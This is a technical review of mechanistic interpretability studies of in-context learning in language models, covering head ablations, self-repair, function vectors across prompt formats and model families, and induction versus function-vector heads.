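The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits with a label, A or B, followed by an unlabelled pair:

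`3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,`

Here the rule is that pairs adding up to more than 7 are labelled A, so the answer is A. This rule belongs to a "hierarchical" family, which also includes rules such as "the first digit is above 3". In a "modular" family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels. To give each one a sign, Wang changed the rule shown in the examples, kept the query the same, and measured how much of the original preference the head's direct contribution restored:

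`d = average of (R_direct − R_corrupted) / (R_clean − R_corrupted)`

R is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Heads with d of at least 0.05 count as supporting, and those with d of −0.05 or below count as opposing. Wang then set each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The first three columns of numbers are changes in R, in nats:

| Task and model | Supporting heads removed | Opposing heads removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without opposing heads |
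|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing the eight supporting heads multiplies the odds of the right label by about 0.78, and removing the six opposing heads multiplies them by about 1.34. The two effects nearly cancel, so removing all 14 heads leaves the average unchanged. Someone who tested only the whole set would conclude that the heads had no role in the task.

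Individual predictions can change even when the average is zero. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 57.6% when Wang removed both groups. On the modular task in the same model, removing both lowered R by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. Large losses on a few prompts can lower the average even when small gains correct the answer on many others.

Removing only the opposing heads raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. A component can harm performance on one task and still be useful in general. Wang gives the example of copy suppression, in which heads make a word less likely when earlier components predict it too strongly. This improves the model's predictions overall.

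The opposition mostly depends on the content of the examples. In each setting, Wang took the head with the most negative average contribution and shuffled its value vectors between positions while keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52–83% of the negative contribution.

The roles also depend on the task, though the groups kept their signs when Wang moved them between the two rule families. In Pythia-410M, removing either rule family's opposing heads also raised the right capital city's logit, by 0.14 and 0.23. But on antonyms, removing the hierarchical task's opposing heads lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so these heads seem to support the right answer there. A change in the right answer's logit is weaker evidence than a change in R, because the probabilities would stay the same if the wrong answers' logits changed by the same amount.

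Wang selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, who kept those with the largest positive average effect. Todd's ranking would leave out a head that opposes the answer on most tasks, but it could include one that supports the answer on most tasks and opposes it on a few. Ranking by effect size and ignoring the sign doesn't solve this, because it mixes supporting and opposing heads. On the hierarchical task, the 20 largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 opposing heads and only 1 of the 27 supporting ones.

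### How other components respond to a removal

The effect of an ablation includes whatever the remaining components do in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads as

`self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution`

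If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* studies the *John and Mary* task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

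Some compensation needs no other head at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream and changes the factor to a smaller S′. If no later component responds, the change in the right answer's logit is

`(S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution`

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the rescaling offsets part of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.06, the change is 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing the head raises the logit of the answer it supported. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases under zero ablation. Their rough estimate is that, across many layers, rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

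Other compensation comes from components that were already cancelling part of the head's effect. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and that causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured the contribution E of other components:

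`E(λ) = own + γλ`

At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The 52 components with negative slopes supported the right answer more, or opposed it less, in proportion to how much of the signal was missing.

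This account can be consistent with backups that appear dormant. If "own" is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing at λ = 1 but 0.5 at λ = 0. The equation fitted seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small on the *John and Mary* task, and all seven had negative slopes. But the evidence comes from only two tasks, and the relationship is linear only between −1 and 1.

### What zero and mean ablation actually change

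Zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a component's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that a value of 2 favours neither. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement reverses its signal, because zero is past the value for "false" (λ = −2 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale). Setting it to zero on the false statement strengthens the signal it already gave (λ = 2).

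Setting this neuron to its average would remove the signal in both cases if the average were exactly 2. But an average over many different statements may not be the midpoint for a particular pair. Mean ablation also keeps whatever the chosen prompts have in common, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out.

The choice between zero and mean ablation changes the result in Wang's main example. With zero ablation, removing both groups of heads from Pythia-410M had no average effect on the hierarchical task. With mean ablation, it lowered R by 0.17 nats (95% interval for the change, −0.27 to −0.08). The supporting heads therefore outweigh the opposing ones when Wang keeps the average output of both groups.

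In Pythia-1B on the modular task, zeroing the supporting heads cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4%. A shift towards one label might explain part of this difference. If all digit pairs and rules were equally likely, always giving the more common label would score about 71%, and always giving the rarer one would score about 29%. On the hierarchical task, always giving the more common label would score about 61%, slightly above the best accuracy before any removal. A similar shift could also explain some of the gain from removing opposing heads. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would show whether it does.

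The choice between replacing a component's output with zero and replacing it with its average matters less when that average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on grammar tests. In five models with average activations near zero, the performance drops under the two methods had correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions. Any remaining damage is then less likely to come from a poor choice of replacement value.

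Removing components can also hurt a task even if they aren't specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models and compared the effect of removing a task's own circuit with the average effect of removing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, removing the task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage with one scoring method and 5.4 points more with another. Many of these circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, so the result may not apply to a set made only of heads. But it shows why removals should be compared with removals of components selected for other tasks, as well as random ones. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, although few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

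### Interventions on single neurons

Ernst and colleagues go to a finer grain than whole heads. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in each head's output at the last token, before the head projects that output into the residual stream. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions, looks for a small set of these numbers to change:

1. For each neuron, subtract the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with ten.
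2. Multiply this difference by a gradient that estimates its effect on the right answer, and keep the n neurons with the largest estimates.
3. Adjust which neurons to use and how strongly to change each one, in up to 50 steps, so that the right answers become more likely.
4. Add the resulting changes while the model runs on new prompts.

The third step matters because the estimates from the second are often wrong. For translation into French in Llama 3.2 3B, Ernst and colleagues tested neurons from the 16 with the highest estimated effects. Some lowered the right answer's score, and others did not raise it in proportion to the strength of the change. Changing two neurons in different layers together sometimes worked best with a different strength for each, which a single strength factor for a whole vector can't provide.

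These are the average accuracies without examples on the six tasks whose answers are not in the prompt:

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Function vector, best layer | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 64 neurons, without step 3 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 64 neurons, with step 3 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| As many neurons as the stream has dimensions, with step 3 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The 64 neurons are fewer than 0.1% of those available, and adding thousands more brought almost no gain. Sets of fewer than 64 worked much better when they could span several layers, while a single layer was enough for larger sets.

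The comparison with function vectors is uneven, because step 3 uses the correct answers to optimise the intervention. Like a trained vector, the selected neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. Removing them from a run with ten examples would test whether the model also needs them in that run.

Some of the neurons that help produce a concept are not specific to it. Ernst and colleagues selected 256 neurons in Gemma-2 9B for each of 150 AxBench concepts. Related concepts tended to share more neurons, which suggests that the sets partly reflect meaning. But 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, even though the concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to topics. These neurons probably help bring any concept into the text.

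## Checking whether an attribution holds for other prompts and tasks

Most of the vectors and heads described so far come from one kind of prompt, a list of word pairs such as `hot → cold, big → small, clean →`. People rarely write such prompts. They are more likely to ask for the opposite of *clean*, or to give four options and ask which is right. If some heads carry "give the opposite" only in lists of pairs, their role depends on the prompt's format as well as the task.

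To check whether an attribution holds for another prompt format, researchers extract a task vector from one format and test whether it still produces the right answers in the other. They can also compare the vectors extracted from the two formats, and the attention heads that matter in each. These tests can give conflicting results, because the same heads may write different vectors in different formats, and two dissimilar vectors may have the same effect.

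### One concept in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson ran this check on seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language, and as English multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

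They selected heads in two ways. One was the average indirect effect over all the formats, which gives function vectors. The other looked for heads whose output depends on the concept but not on the format. For each head h, they measured the similarity of its outputs on every pair of prompts p and q:

`S_pq = cos(a_h(p), a_h(q))`

Opiełka and colleagues score each head by the rank correlation between two tables, S and C. S records how similar the head's outputs are for each pair of prompts. `C_pq` is 1 if prompts p and q show the same concept and 0 otherwise. A head scores highly if, for example, its outputs on French antonym pairs and on multiple-choice antonym questions resemble each other more than they resemble its outputs on plurals. The researchers call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

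The two rankings have mostly different heads at the top. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-50 lists share only 1 head. The lists overlap more in the 8B model, where they share 12 heads, about five times as many as two random sets of 50 would.

Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between word pairs and multiple-choice questions, but had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 within one type of question. The use of different heads for different formats can't fully explain this, because three heads ranked in the top ten for every format in Llama 3.1 70B, and their outputs were also nearly orthogonal across formats. The function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter.

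However, function vectors that are nearly orthogonal can still share a task component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a task part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all distinct parts perpendicular to one another. Each vector then has a squared length of 10. Two vectors for different tasks in the same format have a cosine of 9/10, while two vectors for the same task in different formats have a cosine of 1/10, even though their task parts are identical. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would show whether this is happening.

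**The opposite of "salty".** To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts with three pairs from one concept, then two English–French translations, then a query. With antonyms as the first concept and *salty* as the query, Llama 3.1 70B continued with the translation. It gave *sa*, the start of *salé*, a probability of 49% and *sweet* only 2%. They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points:

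| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | *sweet* +56, *fresh* +16 | *sweet* +49, *fresh* +8 |
| French word pairs | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54, *fresh* +9 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35, *fresh* +12 |

The function vector from English pairs works best. The function vector from French pairs also promotes opposites, but in French (*su* and *dou* are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*). The one from multiple-choice questions mainly promotes the bracket that comes before an option's letter. The concept vector promotes *sweet* whichever prompts it comes from.

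The language signal in the function vectors seems quite general. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Concept vectors from English prompts, however, promoted Spanish antonyms when the ambiguous prompt was in Spanish.

Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a concept already present in the prompt but cannot introduce one. When heads were patched from one format into corrupted prompts of another, no concept-vector head was ever among the five most influential. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that concept vectors are the model's real task representation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the concept for other heads to act on, or may belong to a backup circuit.

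In the same patching experiment, when the source was a multiple-choice prompt and the target a list of English pairs, the best head raised the right answer's probability by 23 percentage points. Its output therefore contained something useful for the other format, despite the low similarity between the two formats' function vectors. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 2 points. The steering experiments may exaggerate the format signal, because Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, while a patch inserts a head's output at its normal size.

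### Instructions instead of examples

A user can also specify a task by describing it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended function vectors to instructions. They had a large model write instructions for about 50 tasks, such as "Reverse the semantic meaning" for antonyms, and kept the five instructions that worked best for each task. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the instruction with random tokens of similar probability, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. They otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure, with 20 heads per model.

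The instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With written instructions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached about 85%, so the vectors recovered only part of the instructions' effect. The vectors worked much better in models that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

Instructions and examples mostly led to different heads. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in each of the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in each of the Llama 3.1 8B models. Random lists would share fewer than one, so there is some common machinery. Instructions also seem to involve more heads with smaller individual effects. Davidson and colleagues measured what each list contributes in the other setting. These are the mean indirect effects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points of probability:

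| Heads selected using | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Davidson and colleagues found that instruction heads have a larger effect in the example setting (0.37) than example heads have in the instruction setting (0.19). They take this as evidence that learning from examples is more basic to these models. But the top heads for examples have larger effects overall than the top heads for instructions. Instruction heads achieve 25% of the example heads' effect in the example setting, and example heads achieve 28% of the instruction heads' effect in the instruction setting. The example heads' share is also higher in the other three models, by a wider margin.

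A second test supports their reading somewhat better. They built mixed vectors by taking the list of heads from one setting, instructions or example prompts, and those heads' average outputs from the other. Vectors that combined the instruction heads with outputs from example prompts mostly lost less accuracy than the reverse combination.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from intervening more strongly.

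A developer might try to detect which task a model has inferred by monitoring the heads that carry tasks in few-shot prompts. The developer could miss the same task when a user describes it in words, because most of the relevant heads would be different. Davidson and colleagues expect further difficulty with prompts that mix several forms or disguise the task. However, their result concerns only function vectors, and other components may respond to the task in both forms.

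Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found candidates for such components. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task rather than possible answers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to *cities* when the task is to name a capital and to *companies* when it is to name a product's maker, whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. On average, 73% of these "lexical task heads" for a task were common to both kinds of prompt.

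That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4 in 20 shared function-vector heads. Davidson and colleagues selected heads for their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues selected them for their content, using the same list of words for both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues' criterion was also lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten tokens was on the list for at least 10% of the prompts.

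The lexical heads influence the answer. Yang and colleagues multiplied the heads' average outputs by a strength factor, inserted them into bare queries, and found similar gains whether the outputs came from examples or from instructions. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a currency instead of a capital, did not have this effect. Across 17 tasks, the intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, so for some tasks these heads are only a small part of the mechanism.

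The heads may also help explain why some wordings fail. Their outputs were stronger on prompts that the model answered correctly, and increasing those outputs corrected some failures. In one prompt, the examples were *Siri: Apple* and *Hwasong-6: North Korea*, and the query was *Bluesmobile*. The intended answer was the maker, *Dodge*, but the second example also fits "name the country", and the model answered *America*. Prompts with such examples tended to activate the heads for "country" more and those for "company" less.

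### Rewording the prompt

Nadaf reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf wrote eight templates. Those for the antonym task include "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". A vector from one template can be tested on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models.

Nadaf calls these vectors function vectors, but they are differences between average residual streams with and without examples, taken within one template, and not sums of head outputs. These are the accuracies for the Llama 3.1 8B base model:

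| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector, same template | Vector, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plurals | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Capitals | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Synonyms | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

For tasks where the vector works at all, changing the template lowers accuracy only slightly, by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Vectors transferred as well between templates of different styles, such as a question and a line of code, as between templates of the same style. When transfer failed, the source template was usually the cause. Antonym vectors reached 92% accuracy with one source template and only 10% with another, and a weak vector performed poorly on every template it was applied to.

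Some of these results look different when compared with the column without a vector. The Spanish vector, for example, adds 27 points in its own template but only 10 in the others, so it loses nearly two thirds of its benefit. Nadaf also reported the best result over many layers and strengths, which raises the scores in both settings.

The same experiments produced the 10 cases in which injection worked but the logit lens failed. For capitals in the Llama base model, the best vector reached 88%, but the lens ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. Correcting each layer's scale and offset before decoding closed only one of the gaps. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an instruction for later layers to carry out, not the answer itself.

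That conclusion fits what Todd and colleagues found, but the size of the gap is misleading for two reasons. First, the lens was applied to runs without the vector, where the model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there was often no right answer to find. Second, the two measures are scored differently. The lens succeeds only if the answer's first token is among its predictions for the next token, whereas steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens. When the task is to name a word's first letter, steering would count as successful even if the model just repeated the word.

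Nadaf also applied the lens after injecting the vector. In the same capitals test, it found the answer at most 7.8% of the time at any later layer. But the lens's output at the last layer is essentially the model's own prediction, and the model gave the right capital up to 88% of the time. These figures seem hard to reconcile unless the answer often came after the next token, or the two tests counted different forms of it. The result doesn't show that the answer was absent from the steered run, but it is still a warning for anyone who monitors a model by decoding its activations, since an injected vector can change the output without the decoder detecting it.

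### Why format matters in one study and not the other

Opiełka and colleagues changed more about the prompt than Nadaf did. Nadaf's templates are all in English and have the same word as the right answer, so a vector that makes an English antonym more likely helps with all of them. When the format changes to multiple choice or French, the right answer becomes a letter or a French word. A vector that encodes the type of answer as well as the task will then make the wrong output more likely.

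Each of Nadaf's templates also contains a keyword that names the task, such as *opposite*, *antonym* or *capital*, so the model can work out what to do without a vector. Vectors worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. An antonym vector may therefore work partly by making the model answer immediately with one word, rather than by making it give the opposite. Injecting a capitals vector into the antonym templates would test this. If antonym accuracy rose as much as it does with the antonym vector, the effect would not be specific to the task.

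The extraction methods also differ. Nadaf subtracts a run with the same template, which removes much of what the template contributes. In the invented example above, subtracting the format part of length 3 would leave only the task part, which is the same in every format. A function vector made from raw head outputs keeps both parts. Until someone applies Nadaf's subtraction to multiple-choice prompts, there is no need to assume that different mechanisms explain the two results.

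Vector similarity is a poor guide to behaviour. In Nadaf's data, the task alone explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Nearly orthogonal vectors could therefore still transfer, so good transfer is not evidence that the vectors are similar.

### Tasks that resist

Spelling a word backwards was one of the two tasks on which Nadaf's vectors did worst, with accuracies between 3% and 39%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 47% with five examples but 19% with the vector, so much of its ability did not transfer. The other task, rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment, is less informative because no model scored above 5% even with examples, which left little ability to transfer. Xiong and colleagues also needed a query-dependent operator for some tasks, including reversing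 a sequence, which suggests that rearranging the input is hard to specify with one fixed vector.

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) split understanding negation into two tasks. In "I do not call customer service often", the model must first find the negating word, *not*, and then its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences from real reviews, using function vectors and the overwriting method of Hendel and colleagues.

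The vectors recovered about 90% of ten-example performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen when the task was to find the negating word, and between 0% and 50% when it was to find the scope. The first result may be less impressive than it looks, because the only negating words in the sentences were *no*, *not* and *n't*. A vector that always promoted the most common of these could score well without helping the model find the negating word in a given sentence. With ten examples in the prompt, both models scored slightly below a simple baseline at finding the negating word.

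The scope results also depended on the answer format. With ten examples and no vector, Qwen scored 76% when asked to copy out the negated words, 70% when asked to put brackets around them, 33% when asked for only the last one, and zero when asked to mark every token with a 0 or a 1. A failed vector could therefore mean that the model has no compact representation of scope, or that it has one but often fails to produce the required output. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested vectors only on sentences that the model got right with examples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the vector still has to convey the output format.

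Overwriting the residual stream generally worked better across prompts and tasks than adding a function vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this may be because overwriting erases the results of earlier layers.

Yang and colleagues tested their lexical heads on two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They found the heads for "country" and "capital city" separately, then strengthened both, which recovered 12–50% of performance. This shows that heads found on single-step tasks still have an effect in a longer chain, but it leaves at least half of the performance unexplained. It also doesn't show how the model puts the steps in the right order, because the intervention supplies both signals at once.

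Researchers can keep a vector's influence from fading over a long answer by adding the vector again at each new token. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) did this to translate whole sentences in 20 directions between English and ten other languages.

Lasnier and colleagues separated two parts of the translation task by corrupting the examples in different ways. In one version, the example translations were correct but in various other languages, which removed the information about the target language. In the other, they were unrelated sentences in the right language, which removed the link in meaning. Because a head's effect can be measured at many tokens in a sentence, they chose the position where the predictions from the clean and corrupted prompts differed most. Measuring at the first token usually identified similar heads, although smaller models were more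 sensitive to the choice of position.

The two kinds of corruption identified mostly different heads. The lists of the top 5% of heads for each kind had about a quarter of their heads in common. Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no examples or instructions. They added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads of each kind, each at its own layer and at every generated token. The translations were about as good as those the model produced when told which languages to use. Adding the outputs of only one kind of head produced poor translations.

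Li and colleagues, by contrast, could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 prompts without examples. They used the usual method of adding one summed vector at the last token. Adding each head's output at its own layer instead, and repeating it throughout the answer, may explain the different result, though the tasks also differed.

A meaning vector from one translation direction also worked about as well in most others, as long as the language vector matched the intended target language. The main exception was Wolof, which the model handles badly anyway. A language vector for French decodes to words such as *French* and *Quebec*, while the meaning vectors decode to unrelated tokens in many scripts.

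The effect of removing the heads depended on the direction of translation. When the model translated from English into other languages, removing 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English, it still wrote English without them, probably because English is its default. The meaning heads mattered most in that direction, and removing them sharply reduced the quality of the translation. An experiment limited to translation into English would have missed most of what the language heads do.

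## Checking whether an attribution holds for other model sizes and families

In GPT-J, ten heads are enough to build a working antonym vector. To check whether the attribution holds in another model, a researcher can ask whether the same procedure produces a working vector, whether the same kind of heads supply it, and whether those heads are in a corresponding place. These questions can have different answers. The procedure may fail in a new model only because its usual settings don't suit that model. It may also succeed in two models that perform the task in different ways, because injecting a vector shows only that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

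### Steering 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and the overwriting method of Hendel and colleagues on models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages. They tried function vectors at every layer, with up to eight different head counts (from 2 to 1,024) and eight strengths, but varied only the layer for overwriting.

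They compared accuracy with the vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task pairs in which the vector recovered a given share of five-example accuracy:

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Overwriting, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

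Poor settings explain many of the failures, but in about a quarter of the pairs no setting recovered even half of the accuracy. The scores in the second row are also biased upwards because they come from the best of many settings (2,048 in a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads), apparently chosen on the same 50 word pairs used for scoring.

The failures have no simple relationship to model size. Overwriting worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors worked fairly well in the OLMo 2 family, but their results varied in Gemma 2 and were especially poor in the 27-billion-parameter model. Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, while overwriting worked worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layers, heads, vocabularies and types of attention, but found no architectural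 pattern that explained the differences.

In some models, the vector worked only when it included so many heads that it hardly narrowed down where the model performs the task. For capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, it had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. In GPT-J, a vector made from two heads came close to the model's best result on the same task.

The study also covered DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by contrasting the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. DoLa's developers had reported results on the Llama family. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy barely changed or fell in the other eight models.

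### Function-vector heads against induction heads

A working vector doesn't show that the same kind of head is responsible in every model. Researchers had proposed function-vector heads and induction heads as rival candidates for the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

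Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for induction by giving each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by a copy of it, and measuring how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in the original sequence. They scored function-vector heads by average indirect effect. They compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. (In the smallest model, 2% of 48 heads is a single head, so the lack of overlap there is weak evidence.) The scores were still related: a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

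Because of that correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced the outputs of 1–20% of all heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

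Induction heads mattered more when the measure was the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much a longer context helps prediction. Earlier work had used this measure, often in small models, to attribute in-context learning to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement.

The comparison favours function-vector heads because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. This bias could explain a gap at any one size, but not why the gap grows as models get larger. The growth doesn't seem to come from stronger individual heads, because function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size. They were high in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and low in Llama 2 7B.

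Yin and Steinhardt also followed induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

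One explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more general function-vector mechanism. Another is that these heads perform several functions, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still has a large effect. But the fact that induction comes first doesn't show that it is necessary. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

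The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) repeats the ablations on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, a "grown" model that started with four layers and gained more by copying them, and a "looped" model that applies one block of layers twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

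Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. All three were trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain this.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function vectors in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that replace some or all of their attention with state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running state. In two hybrid models, the useful function vectors came mainly from the attention layers. Mamba, which has no attention, also had layers whose outputs could make it perform tasks. Such outputs had little effect in its successor, Mamba2, even though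 that model could learn from examples. The researchers speculate that Mamba2 uses another mechanism.

### Where the heads are

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a standard transformer's output unchanged, so head 5 in one model has no special relation to head 5 in a separately trained model. Researchers can compare heads across models only by their roles and approximate depth. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

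Head numbers can be compared between models that share a history. In the model grown from a four-layer network, the 12 strongest induction heads came from four of the original heads, and ten of the 12 came from just two of those. The copies kept their head numbers and recurred every four layers.

Architecture may also affect where induction heads are located. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model with 192 heads in which each layer computes its keys and values from one compressed vector. All five induction heads were in layer 12. The proposed explanation is that the shared vector makes it efficient for them to be in the same layer, but results from a single model can't rule out coincidence.

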